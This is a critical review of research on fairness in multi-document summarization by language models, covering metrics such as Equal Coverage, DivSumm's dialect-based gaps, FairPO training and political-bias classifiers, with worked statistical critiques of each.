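Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage with PerspectiveSumm's BARTScore version of proportional representation. They randomly picked 25 GPT-3.5 summaries on which the two metrics disagreed. Each summarized eight Amazon reviews, none of them neutral. Three annotators rated each summary as leaning negative, fair or leaning positive. If they saw a lean, the metric that pointed in the same direction counted as right, and if they saw none, the metric with the normalized score closer to zero counted as right. Equal Coverage was right in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8.

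Comparing two metrics on cases where they disagree is efficient, but it doesn't show how often either is right in general. The margin is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report a significant difference from a bootstrap test, which resamples the 25 cases, but a standard two-sided sign test on the 17-to-8 split gives a p-value of about 0.11. The annotators agreed with one another moderately, with a kappa of 0.42.

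The instructions to annotators matter more than the statistics. Li and colleagues told annotators that a fair summary pays equal attention to positive and negative reviews. They asked them to list each side's unique opinions, estimate what percentage of each list the summary mentioned, and call the summary fair if the percentages were about equal. An opinion shared by five reviewers counts once on such a list, so the instructions already incorporated the redundancy objection. An annotator who thought a summary should reflect the balance of reviews had no way to say so. Li and colleagues claim only that their metrics agree better with their own definition of fairness, and the test supports no more than that.

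The annotators' task also differs from Equal Coverage. Suppose five supporters write about safety and one about noise, while one opponent writes about deliveries and the other about access, and the summary mentions safety and deliveries. It covers one of two opinions on each side, so an annotator should call it fair. But it covers five of the six supporters and only one of the two opponents, and its EC is 0.083, the same as in the worked example. The researchers also gave the annotators a list of opinions extracted by GPT-3.5. The same model had written the summaries, so an opinion it tends to omit could be missing from both the list and the summary.

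For Coverage Parity, they drew 5,000 bootstrap groups and checked whether each metric identified the sentiment the annotators found over-represented. Coverage Parity agreed with the annotators in 95% of the groups and SOF in 5%. These percentages come from reusing the same few annotated summaries thousands of times, which makes the result look far more decisive than 17 against 8. With only two sentiments, one metric is right whenever the other is wrong, so the percentages measure how stable a single comparison is under resampling.

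### Results for thirteen models

Li and colleagues applied both metrics to thirteen models from six families: GPT, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Claude 3. They used 300 sources from each of five datasets. For reference, they also scored summaries made of randomly chosen source sentences.

| Dataset | One source contains | Groups | EC, thirteen models | EC, random sentences | Most over-represented group |
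|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 product reviews | Sentiment | 0.068–0.088 | 0.062 | Negative (13 models) |
| MITweet | 20 tweets | Political ideology | 0.043–0.048 | 0.028 | Left (13) |
| Article Bias | 4–8 news articles | Political ideology | 0.078–0.127 | 0.078 | Right (10), centre (3) |
| SemEval | 30 tweets | Stance on a topic | 0.025–0.034 | 0.013 | Support (13) |
| News Stance | 4–8 news articles | Stance on a claim | 0.112–0.142 | 0.018 | Against (13) |

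The abstract names Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest model, but Gemma 2 27B has the best overall score for EC and Llama 2 70B has the best for CP. The claim may be based on the average of the two scores, which is lowest for Claude 3 Sonnet. For the four models tested, Equal Coverage and proportional representation gave largely unrelated fairness rankings of individual summaries, with rank correlations ranging from −0.14 to 0.32 and mostly close to zero. *REFER* (2025), a study of prompts for fairer summaries, also splits each summary into single-opinion statements, but still scores them with BUR, UER and SOF rather than coverage metrics.

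Random sentences score as fairer than every model on four datasets and tie with the best model on the fifth. The models may be less even-handed than chance, or the result may come from how the formula works. A sentence copied from one of 30 tweets may be supported by that tweet and hardly any others, in which case coverage is close to zero for both groups, and so is the difference between them. When a model writes a general claim supported by ten tweets, coverage can differ more between the groups.

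EC therefore rewards low coverage as well as equal coverage. If the three-claim summary of the consultation gained three claims that no comment supports, its EC would fall from 0.083 to 0.042. A summary with no supported claims would score 0, the best possible score. Adding a vague claim that all eight comments support, such as "Residents have views on the closure", to the original three would also lower EC, to about 0.06.

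An earlier metric partly guards against this. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) also counts how many reviews imply each summary sentence, but it doesn't divide the reviewers into groups, and low support lowers the score instead of raising it. The metric gives no credit for repeated claims or for trivial ones such as "It is a shoe", which follow from the reviewer having bought the product.

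The direction of the tilts in the table varies by domain. Summaries of tweets favour the left and supporters of the topic, while summaries of news articles mostly favour the right and opponents of the claim, so the table doesn't show that a given model leans left or right in general. Some tilts are also tiny. On MITweet, CP ranges from 0.003 to 0.007, and random sentences score 0.003.

The mix of reviews in the source has a larger effect. Li and colleagues grouped the Amazon sources by whether most reviews were negative or positive. When most were negative, Llama 2 70B gave negative reviews 0.023 more coverage than average and positive ones 0.034 less. When most were positive, it gave negative reviews 0.049 less than average and positive ones 0.012 more. Nearly all the models favoured whichever sentiment dominated, although GPT-3.5 favoured negative reviews in both cases. For all thirteen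 models, a group's relative coverage shifted by an average of 0.056 to 0.087 depending on which sentiment dominated, several times the CP values of 0.008 to 0.022 for the whole dataset.

The researchers balanced their datasets so that each group dominated the same number of sources, because otherwise the mix would affect which group appears favoured. This balance makes models comparable but doesn't match what people read. Li and colleagues advise readers to allow for the over-representation of negative reviews, but for a popular product summarized by Llama 2 70B, that adjustment would go in the wrong direction.

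### Reliability of the entailment model

Everything above depends on the probabilities p_ij. They come from RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one implies the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the model on reviews or tweets, and say they knew of no labelled data for either.

Such data did exist for reviews in ReviewNLI, which Malon had released in 2023. It has 1,920 labelled pairs of an Amazon review and a sentence from a human-written summary. Three crowdworkers judged whether each review mostly supported the sentence, and the majority judgment became the label. Malon also tested several automatic scorers. The best was RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI and applied to whole reviews, the same kind of model that Li and colleagues use. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported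 and on unsupported pairs, was 0.80, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

It reached that accuracy only when Malon counted any probability above 0.04 as support. People require much less than strict implication to accept that a review supports a claim, so the model often gives a low probability to pairs that people would approve. Equal Coverage averages the raw probabilities without a threshold. A reviewer whose text supports a claim in different words might add 0.05 to the total, while one who uses nearly the same words as the summary adds almost 1. If one group tends to write more like the summary than another, Equal Coverage will treat the difference in wording as a difference in coverage. This may especially affect people who write in dialect or with errors.

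Li and colleagues' tuning data also suggest that the scorer misses matches. With the best chunk size, the entailment model found a source text for 88% of the claims in GPT-3.5's summaries and 79% of those in the smallest Llama 2 model's. The researchers chose the size that maximized these figures because they assume that language models seldom invent facts. If so, most of the unmatched claims are the scorer's errors, and each one lowers everyone's measured coverage.

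Li and colleagues also repeated the whole evaluation with two other entailment models and compared how each ranked the thirteen language models. On Amazon, the Equal Coverage rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.95. On MITweet, the Coverage Parity ranking from RoBERTa was essentially uncorrelated with the other two (−0.13 and 0.01). They conclude that the choice of entailment model has little effect, which holds for reviews and most of the news results but not for Coverage Parity on political tweets.

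### FairPO: training on the metrics

Li and colleagues suggested that developers could use the metrics to train fairer models. Three of them, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, did so in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), which presents FairPO, a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to make it more likely to produce answers like the chosen one.

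FairPO needs no human judgments to make its pairs:

1. The model summarizes a source, and the researchers use coverage to find the most over-represented and most under-represented groups.
2. They remove about 10% of the source texts, all from the over-represented group, and have the model write a second summary. They then restore those texts, remove about 10% from the under-represented group, and get a third.
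3. Of the three summaries, the one with the lowest EC becomes the chosen answer and the one with the highest EC the rejected answer.

Removing texts makes the summaries differ more in whom they cover than three attempts at the same source might. This part of the method targets single summaries. To reduce a consistent tilt, FairPO also gives each summary its own weight during training. The weight of a chosen summary with respect to group k is

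w_k = 2 / (1 + (O_k / U_k)^(C_k / τ))

O_k and U_k measure how strongly recent summaries have over- and under-represented the group. C_k is positive if this summary over-represents the group and negative if it under-represents it, and τ is a constant that controls how far the weights can move from 1. If opponents have lately been under-represented twice as strongly as over-represented, O_k / U_k is 0.5. A chosen summary that over-represents them, with C_k / τ = 1, then gets a weight of 1.33, and one that under-represents them to the same degree gets 0.67. The final weight is the average over the groups. Rejected summaries use the inverted ratio, so those that worsen the imbalance get more weight.

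The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 1,000 sources from each of three datasets (Amazon, MITweet and SemEval) and tested them on 300 others. They repeated this with three splits of the data. The comparison methods included ordinary DPO, with pairs also selected by EC; OPTune, which gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in EC; and the fairness prompt from PerspectiveSumm. The table gives averages over the datasets, in hundredths, so 5.14 means an EC of 0.0514.

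| Method | Llama 3.1, EC | Llama 3.1, CP | Mistral, EC | Mistral, CP | Gemma 2, EC | Gemma 2, CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.14 | 1.30 | 5.12 | 1.57 | 5.11 | 1.35 |
| Fairness prompt | 4.80 | 0.79 | 4.68 | 0.88 | 4.78 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 4.72 | 0.94 | 4.39 | 1.03 | 4.46 | 0.62 |
| OPTune | 4.54 | 0.69 | 4.17 | 0.65 | 4.35 | 0.65 |
| FairPO | 4.53 | 0.50 | 4.04 | 0.43 | 4.15 | 0.46 |

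FairPO has the best average for every model. It reduces CP by 62% to 73% but EC by only 12% to 21%, and on Llama 3.1 its advantage over OPTune in EC is negligible. The weights seem to account for most of the reduction in CP. In a test on one split of the data, replacing them with the ordinary DPO objective raised CP for all three models, for example from 0.39 to 0.64 on Llama 3.1. The value of removing texts is less clear, since Gemma 2 had a lower CP without that step. Even after training, the average EC is above the 3.4 that random sentences scored on the same three datasets in the earlier paper, although the samples were not identical.

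### The value of a metric after training on it

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes this effect in language models trained on preferences, where true performance declines as training maximizes the model's score on an imperfect substitute for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports consistent over-optimization with DPO and two related methods, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

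FairPO uses EC to choose its training pairs and coverage differences to set its weights, and the researchers then evaluate it with EC and CP. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this overlap "metric interference" and measured it in machine translation. When they used the COMET metric to pick the best of 20 candidate translations from English into Chinese, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but two metrics based on matching text fell by about four points each. Metrics closely related to COMET also gave inflated scores, so switching to a different metric for the evaluation only helps if it doesn't share the first one's biases. Another entailment model trained on similar data would therefore be a weak check on FairPO.

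Pombal and colleagues expect less distortion when a metric is used in training, as in preference tuning, than when it is used to choose the final output. They tested one indirect case, in which they used metrics to select the training data. Each metric favoured the systems trained on data selected with it, but most metrics scored those systems higher than one trained on random data.

Training a summarizer on an automatic metric has also produced real gains. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) rewarded a model when an entailment model judged that the article implied its summary. The share of summaries that passed this check rose from 64% to 95%. Human raters, who applied a stricter standard, found that the share fully supported by the article rose from 27% to 57%, so the metric used for training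 greatly overstated the final quality. The summaries also became about 18% shorter and copied more from the article.

The equivalent risk for FairPO is that a model learns to lower EC by covering less. The published results give differences in coverage but not how much is covered overall, so they don't rule this out. A comparison by another language model, Prometheus 2, offers some reassurance. FairPO's summaries did at least as well as those from before training on fluency, relevance and factuality for all three models. A model that had learned to add unsupported claims should have done worse on factuality, though vague claims would be harder to catch this way.

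One of the published examples shows another possible side effect. After ordinary DPO, Mistral wrote that a Toshiba tablet "receives generally positive reviews". After FairPO, it wrote that the tablet "receives mixed reviews". If most reviewers liked the tablet, the second version covers the critics better but describes the overall verdict less accurately, and EC would measure only the improvement in coverage.

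Only the paper's human evaluation tests fairness without using the trained metrics. Annotators compared 30 pairs of summaries of Amazon reviews, ten from each model, with nearly the same instructions as in the earlier study. They found FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and DPO's in 9. Li and colleagues again report a significant difference from a bootstrap test, while a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.12. The DPO models had also learned from pairs selected using Equal Coverage, so the comparison shows at most that FairPO is the better way to train on that metric. The annotators did not compare either method with the untrained models, so the paper has no human evidence that training on Equal Coverage made the summaries fairer.

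## DivSumm: measuring the gap between dialect groups

*Analyzing the Dialect Diversity in Multi-document Summaries* (Olabisi, Hudson and colleagues, 2022) introduced DivSumm, a dataset that groups texts by dialect, whereas PerspectiveSumm and the Equal Coverage datasets group them by gender, opinion or speaker. DivSumm contains tweets in three varieties of English, labelled African-American, Hispanic and White-aligned. It has 30 tweets from each group on each of 25 topics, including Beyoncé, the flu and Obama. Because the groups are equal in size, each should get a third of the summary under both proportional and equal representation.

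Ten volunteers made the reference summaries. Two worked on each topic, and each picked five tweets as an extractive summary and wrote five sentences as an abstractive one. They didn't know that the tweets had dialect labels. The tweets are only loosely grouped by topic. For example, one tweet in the NBA set is about Justin Bieber's fans, apparently because "fanbase" contains the letters "nba".

### How a tweet gets its dialect label

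The dialect labels come from a statistical model, not from the people who wrote the tweets. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built the model in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* from 59.2 million US tweets sent in 2013. They used each tweet's location to find its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they averaged the percentages of white, black, Hispanic and Asian residents over all the places the user had tweeted from.

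The model then learns four vocabularies, one for each population, and assigns every word in a tweet to one of them. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the probability that a word belongs to vocabulary k is proportional to

(frequency of the word in vocabulary k) × (n_k + 10 · π_k)

Here n_k is the number of other words in the tweet that the model has assigned to vocabulary k, and π_k is the corresponding group's share of the population in the places the user tweeted from. The census figures therefore count as much as ten extra words, which is a lot in a short tweet. The tweet's wording can still outweigh them, so a tweet from a mostly black neighbourhood may not get an African-American label.

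Olabisi and colleagues kept a tweet if it scored above 0.7 for one dialect and below 0.3 for the others. In Blodgett's model, this score estimates how much of the tweet's wording comes from one vocabulary. Olabisi and colleagues call it a confidence score, but it doesn't estimate how likely the author is to speak the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" and point out that not all African Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African American.

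Good evidence supports the African-American label. Of 31 spellings that linguists had already linked to African-American English, 30 were at least as common in the model's African-American vocabulary as in the others. The construction in "I be tripping" was about twelve times as common in tweets by users with mostly African-American wording as in tweets by users with mostly white wording.

The Hispanic label is weaker. Its use followed the census figures, but the model put Spanish words in the Asian vocabulary, and Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what it had learned for the Hispanic category. They excluded users with 5% or more Hispanic or Asian wording from the collections they used for further tests, but a third of DivSumm depends on the Hispanic label.

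The labels also don't identify opinions. A tweet labeled African-American and one labeled White-aligned may make the same complaint about a referee, so a summary can leave out a dialect group without leaving out an opinion. Researchers can use DivSumm to measure whose tweets a program selects, but not whether the groups' opinions differ.

### Counting tweets in extractive summaries

Olabisi and colleagues measured fairness in extractive summaries by counting the tweets from each dialect group. Their representation gap is the best-represented group's share of the summary minus the least-represented group's. If a five-tweet summary has three tweets from one group and one from each of the other two, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the gap is 0.4.

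The volunteers' selections had a gap of 0.08, with group shares between 29.5% and 37.4%. The gap was 0.04 for a program that uses BERT embeddings, 0.15 for TextRank and 0.17 for a program based on Longformer. Summarizing each dialect group separately and then summarizing the combined results raised the gap for all three programs, probably because nothing in the second step keeps the groups balanced.

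The volunteers' gap of 0.08 comes from averaging each group's share over all the summaries before comparing the groups. It therefore measures corpus-level fairness, where a group's over-representation in one summary offsets its under-representation in another. A single summary of five tweets can't have a gap that small. The most even split is two, two and one, which gives a gap of 0.2, and picking five tweets at random gives 0.42 on average. For TextRank, the researchers found many individual summaries with very high or very low shares of African-American or Hispanic tweets.

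Chance also produces gaps of this size, since randomly selecting five tweets on each of 25 topics would give a corpus-level gap of about 0.09. The two larger gaps may reflect a consistent tilt, but 25 topics are too few to establish one. Portland State University, where the researchers work, says in an overview of the project that the models showed a measurable bias towards White-aligned English. The gap alone can't support that claim because it doesn't show which group was better represented.

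### The fairness gap for abstractive summaries

The 2022 paper gives no gap for abstractive summaries, since their sentences have no single author to count. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, replaced the count with similarity. They compare the summary with each group's tweets by cosine similarity and take the difference between the highest and the lowest score:

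fairness gap = max_k sim(S, D_k) − min_k sim(S, D_k)

S is the summary and D_k is the set of tweets from group k. In an example with invented scores, a summary of the Netflix tweets has a similarity of 0.46 to the White-aligned tweets, 0.41 to the Hispanic ones and 0.34 to the African-American ones, so the gap is 0.46 − 0.34 = 0.12.

The middle score doesn't affect the gap. If the Hispanic score also fell to 0.34, two groups would trail instead of one, but the gap would still be 0.12. A gap of 0.12 also doesn't mean that one group got 12 percentage points more of the summary. Portland State University's overview could give that impression, because it illustrates a fairness gap of 0.23 with a six-sentence summary that has four sentences from one group and one from each of the other two. The counting method would give that summary a gap of 0.5.

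A low gap can also mean that the summary isn't very similar to any group's tweets. On shuffled tweets, Google's Pegasus model had similarities of 0.32 to 0.33 and a gap of 0.01, while Claude 3 Opus had similarities of 0.32 to 0.37 and a gap of 0.05. Pegasus counts as fairer on this measure, even though Claude's summaries were about as close or closer to every group's tweets. Equal Coverage has the same weakness.

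The metric also assumes that a fair summary would be equally similar to all three groups' tweets. Language models usually write standard English, which may resemble the White-aligned tweets more closely regardless of the summary's content, so the score may reflect differences in wording rather than content.

### What happened when one group's tweets came first

Olabisi and Agrawal used the metric to test whether the order of the tweets affects whom a summary represents. Seven abstractive models each wrote four five-sentence summaries of every topic. For one summary, the tweets were in random order. For the other three, all 30 tweets from one group came first, followed by the other groups in turn. The table gives the fairness gap for each version.

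| Model | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Primera | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| LED | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Pegasus | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

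Most models produced summaries that were more similar to a group's tweets when those tweets came first in the input. BART's summaries had a similarity of 0.64 to the White-aligned tweets when those came first, compared with 0.41 when the tweets were shuffled. Averaged over the seven models, coming first raised similarity by 0.11 for White-aligned tweets and by 0.06 for each of the other two groups. In a separate count of shared words, summaries by BART, LED and Primera overlapped up to three times as much with tweets at the start of the input as with later ones. Three extractive programs also favoured the first group.

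Shuffling the tweets barely changed the quality scores, so a developer who checked only those scores would have had no reason to do it. BART's ROUGE score was 0.15 both with the White-aligned tweets first and with the tweets shuffled, although its fairness gap was 0.23 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Averaged over the models, BERTScore stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. UniEval, a trained model that rates coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency, gave the shuffled versions slightly lower scores than the ordered ones.

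The paper concludes that all the abstractive models share this weakness, but its figures for Claude 3 Opus don't fit that conclusion. Claude's similarity to the African-American tweets was 0.32 both when those tweets came first and when the order was random. In all four orders, its summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American ones, so tweet order can't explain the gap. The gap could come from the content Claude selected or from the standard English it wrote in.

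GPT-3.5 had a similar bias on shuffled tweets, which may explain why its gap was smallest when the African-American tweets came first. Going first raised their score to the level of the others, so the small gap probably reflects two biases that offset each other.

Shuffling is still an easy and sensible precaution for tweets or consultation replies, though not for a debate, where the order of the speeches carries meaning. It makes a tweet's position independent of its author's group, but the model may still give more weight to early tweets. The gaps in the table also come from similarities averaged over all 25 topics, so a low figure for shuffled tweets rules out a large consistent tilt towards one group, but summaries of single topics could still be lopsided.

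Newer models also favor early text. Portland State University's overview describes a 2025 study by the same laboratory in which six models, tested in three languages, used about twice as much material from the first quarter of a text as from the last. They did so even with ten-sentence inputs and when the researchers randomized the sentence order. Prompting the models to use only the supplied text and to draw evenly on all of it made their coverage more uniform.

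### FairExtract, FairGPT and combined scores

Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal (2024), in *Fair Summarization*, returned to extractive summaries and developed two methods that guarantee equal representation. Both methods take two dialect groups at a time and select three of 30 tweets from each.

FairExtract turns the tweets into embeddings and pairs each tweet from one group with a tweet from the other to minimise the total distance within pairs. It then chooses one tweet to represent each pair, sorts these representatives into three clusters, and copies the pair at the centre of each cluster into the summary.

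FairGPT instead gives GPT-3.5 the tweets labelled by group and asks it to pick three from each group. A program then matches the answer to the original tweets, because the model sometimes copies only part of a tweet. If the match is too poor or the groups are unequally represented, the model tries again. This took 1.6 repetitions on average and never more than ten.

The researchers define a fairness score F as 1 minus the representation gap, so higher scores are fairer. FairExtract and FairGPT both score a perfect 1.000 by design, because neither can return a summary that represents the groups unequally.

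The scores of the other methods are more informative. TextRank, the BERT-based program and their variants scored between 0.680 and 0.728, and ChatGPT-EXT, which uses GPT-3.5 without a fairness constraint, scored 0.698. The researchers say these scores leave room for improvement in the balance between groups. But a random choice of six tweets from two equal groups has an expected F of 0.70. The unconstrained programs are about as balanced as a random choice, so their scores are not evidence that they prefer one dialect. A program that always chose four tweets from one group and two from the other would have an F of 0.67, only slightly lower, even though it favored the same group every time.

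To compare methods on quality and fairness together, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues rescale each quality score to run from 0 to 1 and average it with F:

combined score = (1 − α) · quality + α · F

The main results use a weight α of 0.5 and five quality scores that need no human-written reference. For example, SUPERT measures how close the summary is to an automatically generated reference, and SummaQA tests whether a model can answer questions about the source from the summary.

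| Method | SUPERT | F | SUPERT+F | BLANC+F | SummaQA+F | BARTScore+F | UniEval+F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.525 | 0.732 | 0.585 | 0.609 | 0.468 | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Random tweets, three per group | 0.526 | 1.000 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.606 | 0.848 | 0.732 |
| ChatGPT-EXT | 0.668 | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.454 | 0.817 | 0.611 |
| FairExtract | 0.530 | 1.000 | 0.724 | 0.758 | 0.607 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
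| FairGPT | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.760 | 0.615 | 0.945 | 0.751 |

Randomly selecting three tweets per group beats ChatGPT-EXT on four of the five combined scores, although ChatGPT-EXT has the best or joint best result on four of the five quality scores. ChatGPT-EXT stays ahead only on SUPERT+F, and by a small margin. Its rescaled SUPERT score is about 0.78, and averaging that with its F of 0.698 gives 0.737. The balanced random selection has a rescaled SUPERT score of only 0.44, but its perfect balance gives it an F of 1, which raises its average to 0.720.

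FairExtract is ahead of the balanced random selection by only 0.001 to 0.015 on four measures and behind by 0.003 on the fifth. Almost all of its lead over TextRank and the BERT-based program therefore comes from the quota, which the random selection also uses. FairGPT's result is more useful, and it is easier to see in the separate scores. Its SUPERT score is 0.644, compared with 0.668 for ChatGPT-EXT, so equal representation reduced quality only slightly by that measure.

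Choosing α requires a judgement about how much quality a user would give up for balance, which the data can't supply. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues lowered α to find the smallest value at which FairExtract still beat the other clustering methods, and report that FairExtract led on most measures at 0.16. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on equal weights, but it doesn't show which weight is right.

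F can rise with little change in a summary's content, as in their example about Chicago. ChatGPT-EXT selected four White-aligned and two African-American tweets, for an F of 0.67. FairGPT kept five of the six and replaced a joke about a gang of "Kitchen Clown Bandits" with a tweet by someone looking for something to do in the city. F rose to 1, but the reader learns no more about what either group thinks of Chicago. The researchers acknowledge that F measures only numerical balance, not the diversity of the content.

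In June 2026, Olabisi introduced FairSummEval, a metric for estimating how fairly abstractive summaries represent social groups. The abstract reports that FairSummEval outperforms the metrics researchers had used for this, but doesn't explain how it works, name those metrics or give the size of the improvement.

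## Political bias in news and opinion summaries: classifying each summary sentence

The metrics described so far for abstractive summaries compare the summary with the texts each group wrote. Researchers who study political bias often use a trained classifier instead to label each summary sentence as left- or right-leaning, or as for or against a proposal. They then compare the proportion of each label in the summary with its proportion in the source.

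### Second-Order SPD

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, trained a RoBERTa classifier on the election tweets that Dash and colleagues used. They left out the neutral tweets, so the classifier labels every text as left or right. It correctly labelled 92% of the tweets held back from training. Since one summary sentence can report both sides, GPT-3.5 splits the summary into statements that each express one opinion before the classifier labels them.

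Their metric, Second-Order SPD, builds on the statistical parity difference, a common measure of how unequally a system treats two groups:

SPD₂ = (T_L − T_R) / 2 − (S_L − S_R) / 2

T_L and T_R are the left's and right's shares of the source texts, and S_L and S_R are their shares of the summary's statements. A score of 0 means the summary is proportional. A negative score means it leans further left than the source, and a positive score means it leans further right.

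In the high-street consultation, supporters replace the left and opponents replace the right. Supporters wrote 75% of the comments. A summary with two statements for the closure and two against scores (0.75 − 0.25) / 2 − (0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25, which is a tilt towards the opponents. A summary with three statements for and one against scores 0.

With only two labels, the formula reduces to T_L − S_L, the left's share of the source minus its share of the summary. The possible scores therefore depend on the source. The lowest possible score is −0.25 when 75% of the tweets are left-leaning, but −0.75 when 25% are. A model that favours the left can thus score much further below zero on right-leaning sources.

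Huang and colleagues tested nine small models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families on balanced, 75% left-leaning and 75% right-leaning sources, with 100 sources of each type and 20 tweets per source. Before any training on the task, the models' average scores ranged from −0.14 to 0.00 on balanced sources, from −0.04 to 0.12 on left-leaning sources, and from −0.35 to −0.20 on right-leaning sources. In that last case, left-leaning content made up 25% of the source but 45% to 60% of the summary. Some of this is a drift towards an even split, which would also produce a right tilt on left-leaning sources. But the models drifted much less on those sources, so this can't explain the whole pattern.

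Training the models to summarize tweets usually made the left tilt larger. BART Base's score on balanced sources went from −0.03 to −0.26 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to −0.05 when the researchers trained only a few added layers. These figures are averages of signed scores, so they measure fairness across the whole corpus, and left and right tilts in individual summaries can cancel out.

### What the classifier adds and what it can get wrong

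A classifier can label a statement without tracing it to its author or recognizing it as a paraphrase of a particular comment. It also avoids a problem with PerspectiveSumm's word matching, in which words that both sides use pull the result towards an even split.

But a stance label can't show whose argument the summary kept. A summary with three statements for the closure and one against scores a perfect 0 whether the objection is about deliveries or disabled access. It would also score 0 if the model made up an objection that neither opponent raised.

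The classifier's mistakes also affect the fairness score. If it mislabels 8% of the statements on each side, a perfectly proportional summary of a source that is 75% left-leaning would appear to be 71% left (0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.08), for a score of 0.04. If it mislabels one side more often than the other, it can make proportional summaries appear consistently tilted. The 92% accuracy was measured on tweets, which read quite differently from a model's summary. The classifier also has no neutral label, so it has to assign a statement such as "Users discussed the debate" to one side.

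In one published result, after a form of training called prefix-tuning, T5 Large scored −0.49 on balanced sources, −0.24 on left-leaning ones and −0.74 on right-leaning ones. By the formula, the classifier labelled about 99% of the model's statements as left in all three cases. Either the model omitted right-leaning views even when the right had written three-quarters of the tweets, or it wrote in a way that the classifier labels as left regardless of content. Both would produce the same scores, so someone would have to read a sample of the summaries to find out which happened.

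Counting statements also ignores quantities. Huang and colleagues adjust for this only by giving a sentence that contains "the minority" half the weight of any other, because the summaries used for training follow a template with that phrase. The weight is the same whether the minority is 5% or 45%, and other expressions of quantity, such as "a few", have no effect.

### FairNews and its five metrics

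In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) applied sentence classification to news. Their dataset, FairNews, has 742 complete articles about 181 events, or about four per event. Every event has at least one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher, as classified by AllSides, a website that rates the political bias of news outlets. The researchers asked thirteen open models from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families to summarize each event, using a short prompt that didn't mention fairness.

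They scored the summaries on five metrics:

- **Neutralisation** is the percentage of sentences that a sentiment classifier for news labels as neutral in tone. Higher is better.
- **Equal Fairness** uses a political classifier to label each sentence as left, centre or right. The score is the gap between the largest and the smallest share, as in DivSumm, so lower is better.
- **Ratio Fairness** applies the same political classifier to the whole summary and treats its confidence in each label as that label's share. The score is the Wasserstein distance from the mix of articles in the source, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. In the paper's examples, moving 10% from left to centre adds 0.1, and moving it from left to right adds 0.2. Lower is better.
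- **Entity Coverage** is the fraction of the people, organizations and places named in the source that also appear in the summary. Higher is better.
- **Entity Sentiment Similarity** takes the two most frequent names that the source and the summary share, and measures how far the tone towards them changes. It is also a Wasserstein distance, so despite its name, lower is better.

The results below are averages over four orderings of the articles.

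| Model | Neutralisation (higher is better) | Equal Fairness (lower is better) | Ratio Fairness (lower is better) | Entity Coverage (higher is better) | Entity Sentiment (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.410 | 0.538 | 0.425 | 0.069 | 0.342 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.405 | 0.586 | 0.409 | 0.092 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.540 | 0.103 | 0.287 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 | 0.578 | 0.517 | 0.091 | 0.296 |
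| Llama 3 1B | 0.416 | 0.569 | 0.509 | 0.069 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.393 | 0.602 | 0.438 | 0.075 | 0.302 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.441 | 0.590 | 0.413 | 0.082 | 0.287 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.417 | 0.613 | 0.420 | 0.067 | 0.309 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.481 | 0.068 | 0.320 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.356 | 0.585 | 0.423 | 0.086 | 0.286 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.411 | 0.553 | 0.470 | 0.093 | 0.282 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.360 | 0.578 | 0.412 | 0.093 | 0.301 |
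| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.533 | 0.496 | 0.589 | 0.080 | 0.297 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models offer the best balance of fairness and cost. The table supports this for the Gemma and Llama families, where Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B are each the best in their family on four of the five metrics. Qwen 2.5 7B leads its family only on entity sentiment, though it ties for first on coverage. Some of the advantage in coverage may come from length, since Llama 3 8B wrote about 400 words per summary and Gemma 3 1B only about 250. The table clearly shows that the largest model in a family isn't always the fairest, but the evidence for an ideal size is weaker.

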